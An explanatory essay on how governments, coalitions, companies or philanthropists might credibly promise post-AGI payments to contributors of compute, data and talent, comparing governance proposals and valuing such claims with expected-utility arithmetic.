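# Promises to pay contributors of compute, data and talent after AGI is built

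## What a post-AGI payment promise is and why one would be made

A post-AGI payment promise is a commitment by a government, a coalition of states, a company or a philanthropist, made before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, to pay those who supply chips, data or skilled work to the project that builds it, once it is built. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do, and do them more cheaply. This definition comes from Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and is much more demanding than what some people mean by AGI. A system that meets it can also do the work of the people who built it.

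A promise to pay contributors after AGI is built could attract compute, data and talent that its maker cannot afford today. It works only if contributors believe that the maker will still pay once it has little further need of them.

### The parts of the promise

Private companies currently do most AI development, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats a US government project to build AGI as a scenario worth planning for. Such a project would need engineers and could not match what companies pay them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* puts an entry-level federal salary at about $55,000, against $145,000 at a mid-tier private technology firm. The gap widens at higher levels. Stock awards at OpenAI reportedly averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie,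 un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare* took from another outlet. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concludes that keeping even hundreds of AI security specialists in government at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and likely impossible under existing pay ceilings.

Suppose a government AGI project offers an engineer the ordinary government salary plus one hundred-thousandth of its profits for the ten years after AGI. The government is the promisor and the engineer is the contributor. Her contribution is several years of work; other contributors might supply data, or compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on. Her claim is what she is promised in return, here a share of profits, though it could be a fixed sum, a prize entitlement or a right to use the AI. The trigger is the event or measurement that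 makes payment due, such as an expert committee finding that the project's system meets the definition of AGI. If the project then earns, say, $500 billion a year in profit, she receives $5 million a year, or $50 million over the ten years. If the project fails, she gets only her salary.

An arrangement without a claim or a trigger is weaker than a promise. Companies are contributing to the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, an AI research effort, in the hope of future revenue, according to Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. Google's public-sector arm pledged $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. As Host describes the arrangement, the companies have no defined entitlement and no event makes anything due to them, so nobody could later show that the government had broken its word. The hope of revenue is evidently enough to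 attract a contribution of that size, but it is less likely to be enough to fund a frontier training run. On Forethought's reading of current trends, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

### Why a promisor would rather pay later

The government in this example defers payment because it either lacks the money or cannot legally spend it on salaries. If the project succeeds, paying a dollar out of vast profits would mean giving up less of what else it wants than paying a dollar out of this year's budget. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) relies on a similar assumption about great powers, that the more resources they already have, the less they value an additional unit.

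The promisor also pays only if the project produces something to pay with. A government that borrowed to match company salaries would still owe its lenders if the project failed. Under a contingent promise, it would owe nothing more after a failure. The contributors would bear that risk instead, so they will want a higher price.

A contingent promise can look cheap in advance, as an example in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) shows. The clause is a pledge by AI companies to donate part of any windfall, meaning profits so large that only a fundamental advance in AI could produce them. In the example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes about $488 billion a year from then on. The paper assumes a 1% chance of this outcome and a 10% annual discount rate, which gives an expected cost today of about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor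 gave in 2015. The expected cost is proportional to the probability, so at a 10% chance it would be about $6.5 billion, and an earlier date would raise it further. A promisor who thinks AGI is both likely and near should therefore expect a much higher cost than the one in the example.

### Why a contributor might accept

The engineer gives up a fairly safe sum for an uncertain one. If a company would pay her $1.5 million a year more than the government does, four years on the project cost her $6 million. In return, the government promises her $50 million if the project succeeds. Whether that promise is enough depends on how likely the project is to succeed, how likely the government is to pay if it does, and how much she values money she receives later.

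Unlike a high salary, the offer pays out when AGI can do her job for less than she costs, so her claim acts as insurance against losing her earning power. This is an inference from the definition of AGI rather than a finding, and it weakens if AGI makes everybody so rich that another $50 million changes little.

Forethought's essay on early agreements uses the example of insuring a house against lightning. The owner and insurer can both gain from a contract made before a strike, but not after it. Similarly, once everyone can see who has built AGI, the winner has no reason to sell shares in the result cheaply.

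Motives other than money will matter too, though it is hard to say in which direction. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, from March 2026, says that researchers with competing offers have commanded packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but that values have often outweighed money for the most sought-after people. Its evidence includes two senior employees who left OpenAI, citing values and principles, after the company announced a deal with the Pentagon. Two resignations do not prove much, and such values could drive people away from a public project as well as draw them to it. One of the two objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a government with AGI might well pursue. Forethought's note adds that foreigners may grow nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States alone would end up dominant. A stake in the result might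 ease that worry.

### Company shares as promises of this kind

Ordinary shares in an AI company already work like this. Someone puts in money or labour now, and the return comes out of later profits, if there are any. OpenAI in 2019 was a nearly pure example. It had never earned any revenue and had no plans to, as Brian Merchant recounts in a piece for the AI Now Institute, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience that the company had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. Stock options show how much the value of such a claim can differ before and after the event. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of over $5.3 billion before tax.

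Shareholders have some advantages over the engineer. They can often sell their shares before AGI arrives, and the company may earn profits from ordinary products even if AGI never arrives. Courts also have long experience protecting shareholders. The engineer's claim has no market unless the government creates one, and the government both owes her the money and makes the law under which she would have to sue.

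Still, shares ultimately depend on the same institutions as promises. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that equity will have value after AGI only if the present system of laws, contracts and property rights survives. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) favours widely held shares as the basis for governing AGI, but concedes that investors may reasonably fear expropriation, in which a government takes their property or its value through seizure, special taxes or rules. He thinks AGI companies may be more exposed than defence contractors, because they would earn enormous profits, create few jobs and perhaps be blamed for destroying many.

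### Why the promise is hard to believe

The difficulty is that the engineer does her work before the promised payment is due. By the time the trigger occurs, her work is in the system and she cannot take it back. The AGI can also do her job, so the project does not need her to stay.

A firm that cheats its staff out of their bonuses will struggle to hire other engineers next year, and that risk does a lot to keep firms honest. A project that has AGI in the strict sense no longer needs to hire anyone, so it lacks this reason to keep its promises. Under a looser definition of AGI, the project would still need people for a while, and the pressure to pay would last about as long. Suppliers of compute are a partial exception because AGI still runs on chips and electricity. A supplier who controls future deliveries keeps some leverage, though none from the chips already handed over.

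Economists call the promisor's side of this problem time inconsistency, which means that the maker of a plan no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the government, the engineers' claims will cost it 10, and the project succeeds if they join. If the government promises to pay and does, it keeps 90. But once AGI exists, it could keep all 100 by refusing to pay, and paying would no longer gain it anything. Unless the government can bind itself to pay, the engineers will foresee this and stay at their companies, leaving it with nothing instead of 90.

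A promise to pay contributors after AGI is built may be broken even if it was made sincerely. The minister who signs it may intend to pay, but a successor facing a deficit may not. Patents are a familiar example of the same problem. Before a drug exists, a government wants to promise its inventor a monopoly, but once it exists, patients would be better off if anyone could make it.

The government might still keep its promises out of habit, law or decency, because doing so would take only a small share of its profits. If a thousand engineers hold claims like the one above, they cost the government $5 billion a year out of $500 billion, or 1%. That gives the engineers some reassurance, but other people will also ask for that money, and many of them will be voters.

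Hold-up, in which one side renegotiates after the other has made investments it cannot recover, can happen well before AGI is built. Suppose the engineer joined because she valued the project's whole offer at 10 and a company's at 6. Three years later, she has let her company shares lapse, she cannot show her secret work to another employer, and her best outside offer is worth 3. The project then announces new terms worth 5. She stays because 5 is still more than 3, but she would have taken the company job if she had foreseen the change. Contributors can do the same to the promisor. For example, the owner of the only data centre large enough for the final training run might double its price a month before the run starts.

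Both dangers appear in plans for states. Forethought's essay observes that a power confident it could take most resources for itself has a strong reason to defect from an agreement to share them, and that if the parties renegotiate at a fixed date, whoever is stronger by then will get the better terms. The group's own draft treaty for an international AGI project sets up an interim arrangement, with definitive terms to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Members could therefore still bargain over the final division after committing their money and chips. Outside the treaty text, the same note proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States took full control of the centres after creating AGI.

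The government needs a credible commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave the actor worse off, and calls it credible if others believe the actor will follow through. By this definition, the minister's sincere promise is not yet a commitment, because the successor could drop it without losing anything.

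### Attracting, repaying and sharing

People propose payments after AGI for at least three purposes: to attract compute, data and talent, to repay those who have already contributed, and to share the benefits with those who contributed nothing. They often conflate these purposes, but terms that suit one may be useless for another.

A promise meant to attract compute, data or talent has to come before the contribution and be large enough to change somebody's decision. Anything promised to an engineer who would have joined anyway does not serve that purpose.

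Paying people for past contributions cannot change what they did, so the case for it rests on whether they deserve the money, which is open to dispute. A commenter on the forum post *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* found it hard to accept that founders and early investors of AGI companies should earn extremely high returns, because the commenter believed they had increased the risk of existential catastrophe. But reliably rewarding past work can attract new work, because people will expect to be rewarded for it. In a comment on *Retroactive funding for alignment*, one of the people behind a platform called Impact Markets describes payouts that would be made if humanity has survived AGI, or has survived a year with it. They tried for about two years to set up something similar, but could find no more funders after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed.

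*The Windfall Clause* and a growing body of work on redistribution propose ways to share the gains from AGI with everyone. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares proposals such as sovereign wealth funds, in which a government owns capital and pays out the dividends, while *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) looks to partnerships among states and new institutions. There may be excellent reasons to share this widely, but doing so gives an engineer no incentive to join the project, since she gets her portion either way.

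A single plan can serve more than one purpose. Forethought's draft offers members equity in return for money, goods or services, and reserves 10% for all countries in good standing. To qualify, a country must give up frontier training of its own, so the reserved share rewards restraint, which is valuable to the project even though it isn't compute, data or work.

### A thin literature

Very few texts directly address what to promise the suppliers of compute, data and talent, and how to make them believe it. Forethought describes its note, one of the more concrete plans, as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* belongs to a related discussion about promises to AI systems, which faces much the same problem of trust. Anyone designing a promise to human contributors has to draw the rest from governance proposals, forum debates,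 AI companies' current contracts, contract law, the economics of commitment, and the record of states and firms that promised to pay later, all of which still needed people.

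## Choosing who promises and what is promised

Several writers have proposed that a coalition of states, a company or a philanthropist promise payments from the wealth that AGI would create. Few of these proposals would pay people for building AGI. Most would pay states for holding back, or pay everybody regardless of what they had done. A designer can still use them, often by keeping the form of payment and changing who receives it.

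### A coalition that pays in shares

The most detailed plan for states is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to chip supply. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China from joining, but both could join later.

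Members would contribute money, goods or services and agree not to train frontier models without the project's approval. In return they would get profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, but would itself own the resulting models. Forethought divides the project's equity as follows.

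| Shareholder | Equity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Money, goods or services |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% | Money, goods or services |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Restraint |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% | Money, in stages |

The 15% for the eight other founders must be their combined share, since the shares add up to 100%, so they would average slightly less than 2% each. Half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half according to population. The project would sell the last 23% gradually to pay for successive training runs.

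Suppose the project needs $1 trillion and sells all its equity except the reserved 10% at a single price. A member that invests $10 billion then holds 0.9% of the equity. If the project earns the $500 billion a year imagined earlier, the member receives $4.5 billion a year and recovers its investment in a little over two years.

If a member contributes chipmaking machines instead of money, somebody has to price them, and the draft treaty does not specify who. The machines may also belong to a firm rather than to the state that joins. ASML, a Dutch company, makes such machines, so either the Dutch government would have to buy them from ASML and contribute them, or ASML would have to buy shares on its own account. Forethought would give companies a share of the profits but no votes.

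The votes matter to anyone relying on those profits. Most decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States holds by itself. Forethought's list of major decisions that need two-thirds includes choosing the developer, deploying models and changing the treaty, but not how much profit to pay out. The United States could therefore apparently decide alone to spend the profits on something else, such as another training run. The founders together hold 67%, just enough to amend the treaty over the objections of everybody who bought shares later. This is an inference from the draft. A final treaty could easily protect dividends, and a buyer should ask for that protection before paying.

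Forethought expects an international project to attract talent mainly because people would trust it more. Besides reassuring foreigners, it could win over leading American researchers who are reluctant to work for a government, and make them more willing to accept arduous security rules. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the same note, adds that this could work especially well if the president at the time were unpopular among machine-learning researchers.

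Even if all of this is true, none of it involves paying the researchers. The engineer from the earlier example would have no claim on the project's profits unless she bought shares like any other investor. Her employer might pay her in its own stock, but the project would own the models, so that stock would be worth only what the employer could earn from its contract and its other business. A designer could fix this by setting aside just one percentage point of the 23% for staff, enough to pay a thousand engineers $5 million a year each.

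For chips, Forethought relies more on guaranteed demand than on profit shares. Governments could commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would make expansion less risky for the chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In exchange, the United States would get priority access to cutting-edge chips, and its project might become the only customer for the most advanced ones. The suppliers would not be worse off if overall demand rose enough. Forethought also suggests that Taiwan might get discounted equity in exchange for providing chip factories.

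A firm order for chips pays the supplier on delivery, before AGI exists, so a supplier who doubts that the project will keep its word would probably prefer an order to a share in the project. A share is more useful for the part of the bill that the members cannot afford to pay on delivery.

The states that supply chips could also threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or to sell them to China instead. Their membership would therefore partly reflect bargaining power that they have before AGI and may lose afterwards, which gives them a reason to insist on good terms early.

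Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its plan as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and the case for any international project as tentative. Its author worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentration of power, and has become more hesitant since first writing the note. American leaders would be more willing to join if they expected AI to start improving itself extremely quickly, but the author thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. Forethought does not currently plan to take most of this work further.

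### Paying states to hold back

The countries in good standing would earn their 10% through restraint, including not attacking members. Other writers have built whole proposals around this exchange, usually calling it benefit sharing.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a pact led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and prevent outsiders from undercutting the pact, largely by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing. The states that gain most from AI would compensate other members, mainly those in the Global South, for the burdens of regulation and of keeping dangerous AI from spreading. The compensation could be cheaper access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training for local people and institutions, or cash. O'Keefe thinks recipients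 should take the lead in saying what they would find attractive.

The pact does little for contributors to AGI. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies account for over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and the agreement depends on their ability to cut off violators. But this means the countries that supply compute are among those that pay. A Dutch or Japanese firm that lost sales because of the export controls would receive nothing under the proposal, though a designer could add compensation.

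O'Keefe also wants benefits that a state cannot keep after breaking the agreement. Handing over chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would therefore be dangerous. Access to a model over the internet is safer because the provider can switch it off. A revocable benefit makes sense when the recipient has promised continuing restraint. But if an engineer has already done her work, the government needs no such protection, and a revocable benefit only lets it cheat her. Payments for restraint should probably be revocable, but payments for work or chips already delivered should not.

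*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what states and companies could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. The paper focuses mainly on low- and middle-income countries, and only some of the motives it discusses involve a bargain, but its categories help in choosing what to promise a contributor.

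Money is the most flexible of these. Recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else, so Dennis and colleagues think many would prefer it to benefits in kind of the same value. The money could come from company profits, taxes or a fund. They discuss one such fund, in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow in value as AI companies did, so a promisor holding such shares would have more to pay with when a promise fell due after AGI.

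Access to AI systems may cost the promisor less, but it is harder to value. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if market forces spread the benefits anyway, and they point to falling prices and freely downloadable models near the frontier. A promise of access is therefore worth only as much to a contributor as the access she could not have bought. It would be worth far more if the project kept its best systems off the market than if it sold them cheaply to everybody.

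The most obvious use of shared resources is to pay in compute. Paying a chip supplier in chips would be odd, but a country or university that lent a data centre before AGI might accept a larger amount of computing time afterwards. However, the project might still be short of compute itself.

Dennis and colleagues are wary of relying on governments to send money abroad. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. The comparison is imperfect because aid is a gift and a post-AGI payment would be a debt, but foreign contributors should expect some of the same political resistance. If a leading AI state withdraws its promise, recipients who planned around it can also end up worse off than if they had never been promised anything.

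Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, doubts that money and access would be enough for the United States to secure more than ordinary cooperation from China, such as an agreement to stop developing very advanced AI. He distinguishes between sharing benefits, such as economic aid or monitored access to AI models, and sharing power, such as a veto over deployment, a copy of the model weights or offensive military technology. Only sharing power substantially changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. China might refuse to give up its own programme for benefits that the United States could later withdraw, but a share of power would leave it with some means of protecting itself.

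The distinction between benefits and power is blurry, as Justen says, because a very lucrative and irrevocable payment also starts to look like power. It still helps in deciding what each contributor can reasonably ask for. An engineer with a claim to $50 million has only a benefit, while Forethought's plan would give founding states both profits and power. They would vote on major decisions, and founders other than the United States would have half of the computing capacity on their territory.

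Justen's essay is mainly about restraint, but it includes one example of compensating a contributor to AGI. The United States could offer Taiwan, or another state in the supply chain, more military protection and financial benefits in return for a secure supply of critical inputs. It could also offer a seat in important discussions. The protection could begin immediately, unlike a share of later profits.

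He also lists ways to limit a promise of AI access. The United States could provide a model made for one purpose or a model one to three generations old, and it could monitor users or slow the system down. These options would let a promisor share AI without giving away its most dangerous capabilities. But they would also let it technically fulfill a vague promise with a slow, obsolete model. A contributor who accepts payment in access should therefore ask for a definite standard, such as the same model and speed that the project's best customers get.

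In a footnote, Justen suggests that the US government may not have much to share. The benefits of advanced AI may go mainly to companies, leaving the government with higher tax revenue. The government could still pay cash, but it could not promise model access or seats on a company's board without the company's agreement or a new law. Whoever designs the promise should check that the promisor will control what it promises.

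### Company shares open to the world

The companies that build AGI would control the models and the profits from the start. In Bostrom's model, open global investment, one or more such companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world and operate under rules set by their home government. His example is a single publicly traded company in the United States with three classes of share. Every class receives a portion of the profits, but in his illustrative numbers a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000.

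Anyone in the world could buy class A shares. The company could restrict class B and C shares to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. It could also allocate some class C shares to key parties as founder shares. Foreign governments, even those of rival powers, could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country.

Separating profits from votes gives a designer more freedom. A company could pay a large group of engineers or suppliers generously in class A shares without losing control of its decisions. A state that worries about what the company will do with AGI could ask for more votes instead. Bostrom suggests that the United States might offer other countries the right to buy class C shares if they join it in restricting exports of AI chips.

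Bostrom has three main reasons for preferring this model. It relies on established property law, which he thinks may be sturdier than a new institution designed for AGI. It gives powerful people in many countries a personal interest in defending the company's property, which could affect whether the promise holds. It is also close to what already exists, so it has a realistic chance of happening. Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded, and large investors from countries friendly to the United States can probably negotiate to buy shares in the private AI companies.

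He also compares it with an "Intelsat for AGI". Private investors could supply most of the money, which matters because many governments would struggle to fund a project large enough to lead the world. Ordinary company law would also be quicker to use than a treaty. But the company would pay most of its taxes to its home country, so foreign governments might do better under a treaty that gave them their shares of the profits free of American tax.

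Bostrom proposes open global investment as a way to govern AGI rather than to recruit contributors. It would pay contributors of capital, but he sets no terms for engineers, data providers or chip suppliers. Adding them would be simple, since companies already grant shares to staff and could issue shares to suppliers in place of cash. The shares would have to be new, because a pension fund that buys an existing share from another investor gets a claim on AGI's profits without giving the company any money.

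The number of competing companies also matters to a contributor. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there are several, one may end up with most of the profits, and an investor can prepare for this by owning shares in each. An engineer paid mostly in her employer's shares cannot easily do the same, and would lose most of her pay if a rival won. A government that wanted to attract engineers to several companies could offer them units in a fund that held shares in all the companies. None of these writers proposes exactly this for contributors, although the public fund that Dennis and colleagues discuss comes close.

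OpenAI originally capped investors' returns. Dennis and colleagues describe how returns above a certain high rate were to go to a non-profit organisation, which could distribute them as it saw fit. By early 2025, the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to drop the cap to become more attractive to investors. One company's experience isn't enough to determine how high a cap should be, but it suggests that investors whose money is in demand will press to have caps removed. A promisor that wants to keep a cap should expect to offer investors something else or accept less money.

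### A pledge to humanity

In the Windfall Clause, which OpenAI's original structure resembled, the promisors are also companies. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of windfall profits. Each company would later donate a portion of any such profits, and that portion would rise as its profits grew relative to the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues propose using the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from the AI that produced it. It could pay for retraining people who had lost their jobs and for socially useful activities that markets don't fund.

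A pledge to everyone gives the engineer no financial reason to work on AGI. As a side effect, though, it might make her prefer a company that had made one, much as Forethought expects people to prefer an international project.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an American company can legally pledge to give away billions of dollars, even though its managers have a duty to act in its interests. Courts generally defer to managers' business judgment, and have upheld charitable gifts on the theory that giving benefits the company. They also judge a decision by what was reasonable at the time, rather than by how it turned out. If the chance of a windfall is tiny when the company signs, the expected cost of the pledge is tiny too.

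That argument becomes weaker as AGI approaches and the expected cost rises. Dennis and colleagues are less confident in it to begin with, and suggest that a large pledge could cost a company more than the benefit to its reputation is worth, which would create a legal difficulty. A promise to contributors should be easier to justify legally, because the company gets an engineer's work or a supplier's chips in return and its managers need not defend the payment as charity. O'Keefe and colleagues rest part of their legal case on stock options, which are an ordinary way of paying contributors.

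A company could make both promises, but would then have to say which payment it calculates first. In the earlier example, the clause takes nearly a tenth of the company's $5 trillion profits. If the engineer has a claim to one hundred-thousandth of the profits, she gets $50 million a year if her share is calculated before the donation and about $45 million if it is calculated after. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies could use strategic accounting to avoid donations, and the same accounting could reduce payments to anyone with a claim to a share of profits.

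"The Windfall Clause" accepts that taxing the windfall might be better overall. It favours the clause partly because a clause requires the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority. This is also a reason for companies, rather than governments, to make the promises to contributors, at least when time is short, because a company can offer a share of its profits while legislators may still be debating whether AGI is possible.

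### Prizes for finished work

A promisor who offers shares has to choose the contributors in advance, while one who offers a prize can wait to see whose work was valuable. Philanthropists who do this call it retroactive funding. They announce what kind of result they want and pay those who have achieved it. Someone who needs money before the prize is paid can sell an investor an impact certificate, which carries a right to the future prize.

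*Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* gives an example of how to calculate a payment that depends on success. Suppose a fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well. An investor pays the $20,000 instead and holds a certificate that the fund will buy if the conference succeeds. The fund would then have to pay $40,000 for the investor to break even on average. If the conference fails, the fund pays nothing and the investor loses the $20,000. A promise to pay contributors after AGI is built divides the risk in the same way.

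However, the arrangement was much weaker than a binding promise, because four philanthropic funders had only expressed an interest in paying for successful projects in that round. Investors also could not keep their winnings. A person who put $100 into a project that doubled in value could choose a charity or another project to receive the $200. This might suit a donor, but it would not persuade an engineer to give up $6 million in salary.

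The organisers' experience has been mixed at best. Manifund, a charity that funds other charitable projects, set out to make markets in impact certificates work. One of its founders concludes in *What happened to impact markets* that its small trials "didn't pan out". The system was too complicated for the sums involved, and few people had the skills to pick promising projects. After the first round of funding, the organisers had nothing to judge for six months while the projects ran. Nobody signed up when the founder offered a session on the subject at a conference about the world after AGI.

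The Impact Markets platform could find no more funders for its prizes after FTX collapsed, but its organisers still attracted some donors. In *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact*, Drescher and goblin reported over $450,000 in "donor interest" in October 2023, around the time they turned the platform into an evaluator of AI safety charities. But someone willing to donate now may not be willing to promise a prize for later. One of the organisers has suggested a chain of funders with different horizons. An early funder could buy a certificate after a year, say, and sell it to another who was prepared to wait until after AGI. The person who did the work would be paid sooner, but the chain would still need a final buyer.

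These experiments were small and paid for charitable work, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a government offered billions. The loss of the funders is more relevant, because a philanthropist who promises to pay after AGI must keep both the money and the intention to pay until then. FTX lost its wealth well before any prize for surviving AGI could have come due.

Manifund's founder still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but recommends a simpler version. Projects would become companies, early funders would buy their shares, and larger funders would later pay the companies prizes or buy the shares at a higher price. Such shares are the kind of claim that Bostrom recommends. The founder also writes, presumably half in jest, that the final buyer of impact will probably be God, or an artificial superintelligence that shares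 human values. Some people may really work today in the hope that such a superintelligence will reward them, but no one who could bind it has promised them anything.

A 2025 proposal for medical prizes has a more conventional promisor, Congress, which would set aside 1% of any windfall in federal revenue up to 2040. The money would go to those responsible for medical advances, with equal payment for each year of healthy life they added. The windfall is the revenue clearly above what historical growth would have produced. In the proposal's example, revenue in 2032 is $16.5 trillion instead of an expected $6.2 trillion, and $6 trillion of the difference counts as windfall, so the prize fund that year is $60 billion. The $16.5 trillion looks too high, because it assumes growth of 15% a year from 2028, and five such years would only double revenue. But the rule works the same way with a smaller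 number.

A panel of three to five of the most respected AI systems would judge the prizes. Each year's fund would reward work done several years earlier, so the 2031 fund might reward advances made in 2025. Until then, investors who expected a windfall would fund the work. In the author's example, a start-up sells a weight-loss supplement cheaply and loses moderate amounts for a few years because its backers see more than a 10% chance of winning $1 billion.

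Only people who expect AGI fairly soon would invest on these terms. This helps the promisor because legislators who expect nothing unusual to happen will think the law costs nothing and have little reason to oppose it, though they will also have little reason to support it. The author also admits that investors would place almost no value on a presidential promise, and only a bit more on a law passed by Congress.

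The proposal would pay for medicine, and its author hopes it would draw some investment away from AI. A government could use the same kind of fund to pay the builders of AGI, but judging their contributions would be harder. Judges can compare very different treatments by the years of healthy life they add, but they have no comparable unit for dividing a prize among the engineer who improved a training method, the owner of a data centre and the writers whose books the system learned from.

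An alternative proposal is for Bill Gates to promise 10% of the windfall profits from his foundation's investments. A foundation that owns shares in AI companies may be far richer after AGI, and it could promise part of that gain without cutting its present grants. Contributors would also have better reason to think it will be able to pay than a foundation that holds only cash, which will be no richer after AGI.

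### The proposals compared

The last column of the table shows whether a proposal would give people, firms or states a claim on later wealth in return for helping to build AGI. None of the proposals includes terms for data suppliers.

| Proposal | Promisor | Recipients | In return for | Form | Does it pay contributors to AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | A project owned mainly by states | Member states, other investors and countries in good standing | Money, goods and services; restraint | Profit shares, with votes for states | Yes, states and investors, but staff only if they buy shares |
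| "Chips for Peace" (O'Keefe) | States that gain most from AI | Member states, especially in the Global South | Safety regulation and export controls | AI access, computing capacity, training, cash | No |
| International benefit sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Leading AI states or companies | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Cooperation, or nothing | Resources, AI access, money | No, but the forms are reusable |
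| Strategic benefit sharing (Justen) | The US government | Allies and rivals | Restraint or supplies | Money, AI access, security, seats in discussions | Only supply-chain states such as Taiwan |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | One or more AGI companies | Shareholders worldwide | Capital | Shares in profits, with differing votes | Yes, investors; staff and suppliers if the company grants them shares |
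| Windfall Clause (O'Keefe and colleagues) | AI companies | Humanity at large | Nothing | Donations from very large profits | No |
| Retroactive funding | Philanthropists | Charitable projects and their backers | Successful work | Prizes, sometimes through certificates | Not in the trials so far |
| Medical windfall prizes | The US government | Those responsible for medical advances | Years of healthy life | Cash prizes | No |

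## Working out what a promise is worth to a contributor today

To compare a post-AGI claim with a company's salary, a contributor needs to know what the claim is worth in money today.

### The chance of payment

The promisor pays only if the project succeeds, the legal and political order survives and the promisor keeps its word. The chance of payment, p, is the product of three probabilities:

p = s × o × h

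Here s is the chance that the project builds AGI, and o is the chance that the order survives, meaning that no event such as a war, a coup or humans losing control of the AI makes the claim meaningless whatever the promisor wants. The honour probability, h, is the chance that the promisor then pays. A change of government could lower h.

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so o is the chance that the order survives a successful AGI project. That may be lower than its chance of surviving the next ten years in general, because AGI is one of the likelier things to upset it. A contributor who bases her estimate on her general confidence in her country's courts may therefore overestimate p.

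Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer has $2 million and a government promises her $50 million if its project builds AGI. She thinks the project has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the order would survive and, if it did, a 50% chance that the government would pay. The probability of payment is therefore p = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, and the expected payment is 8% of $50 million, or $4 million.

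A pension fund with hundreds of unrelated investments might value the claim at close to $4 million. The engineer has only one such claim and a 92% chance of getting nothing from it, so she should value it at much less.

### What the chance is worth to her

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Going from $2 million to $4 million would improve the engineer's life as much as going from $4 million to $8 million. With this assumption, she can work out her certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum today that she would value as highly as the promise.

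1. The payment would raise her wealth from $2 million to $52 million. That is a factor of 26, or about 4.7 doublings.
2. She has an 8% chance of those 4.7 doublings, which is worth as much to her as 0.08 × 4.7 = 0.376 of a doubling for certain.
3. Since 2 to the power of 0.376 is about 1.3, that would take her from $2 million to $2.6 million.

Her certainty equivalent is therefore about $0.6 million. For starting wealth w and a promise of X, the general formula is w × (1 + X/w)^p − w.

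If the honour probability rises to 0.9, p becomes 0.144. The promise is then equivalent to 0.144 × 4.7 = 0.677 of a doubling, which would take her to $3.2 million, so it is worth $1.2 million. The table shows other versions of the offer.

| Promised payment | Honour probability | Chance of payment | Expected payment | Value to her today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.5 | 8% | $4 million | $0.60 million |
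| $100 million | 0.5 | 8% | $8 million | $0.74 million |
| $50 million | 0.9 | 14.4% | $7.2 million | $1.20 million |
| $50 million | 1 | 16% | $8 million | $1.37 million |
| $5 million | 0.9 | 14.4% | $0.72 million | $0.40 million |

Doubling the payment raises the promise's value to the contributor by only about a quarter. Removing all doubt that the government will keep its word more than doubles the value, even though the expected payment is the same in both cases. A $5 million promise that she mostly believes is worth two thirds as much to her as a $50 million promise that she half believes, though its expected payment is less than a fifth as large. The smaller promise may also be easier to believe, because the government would gain less by breaking it. So a promisor should usually try to become more credible before it offers more money.

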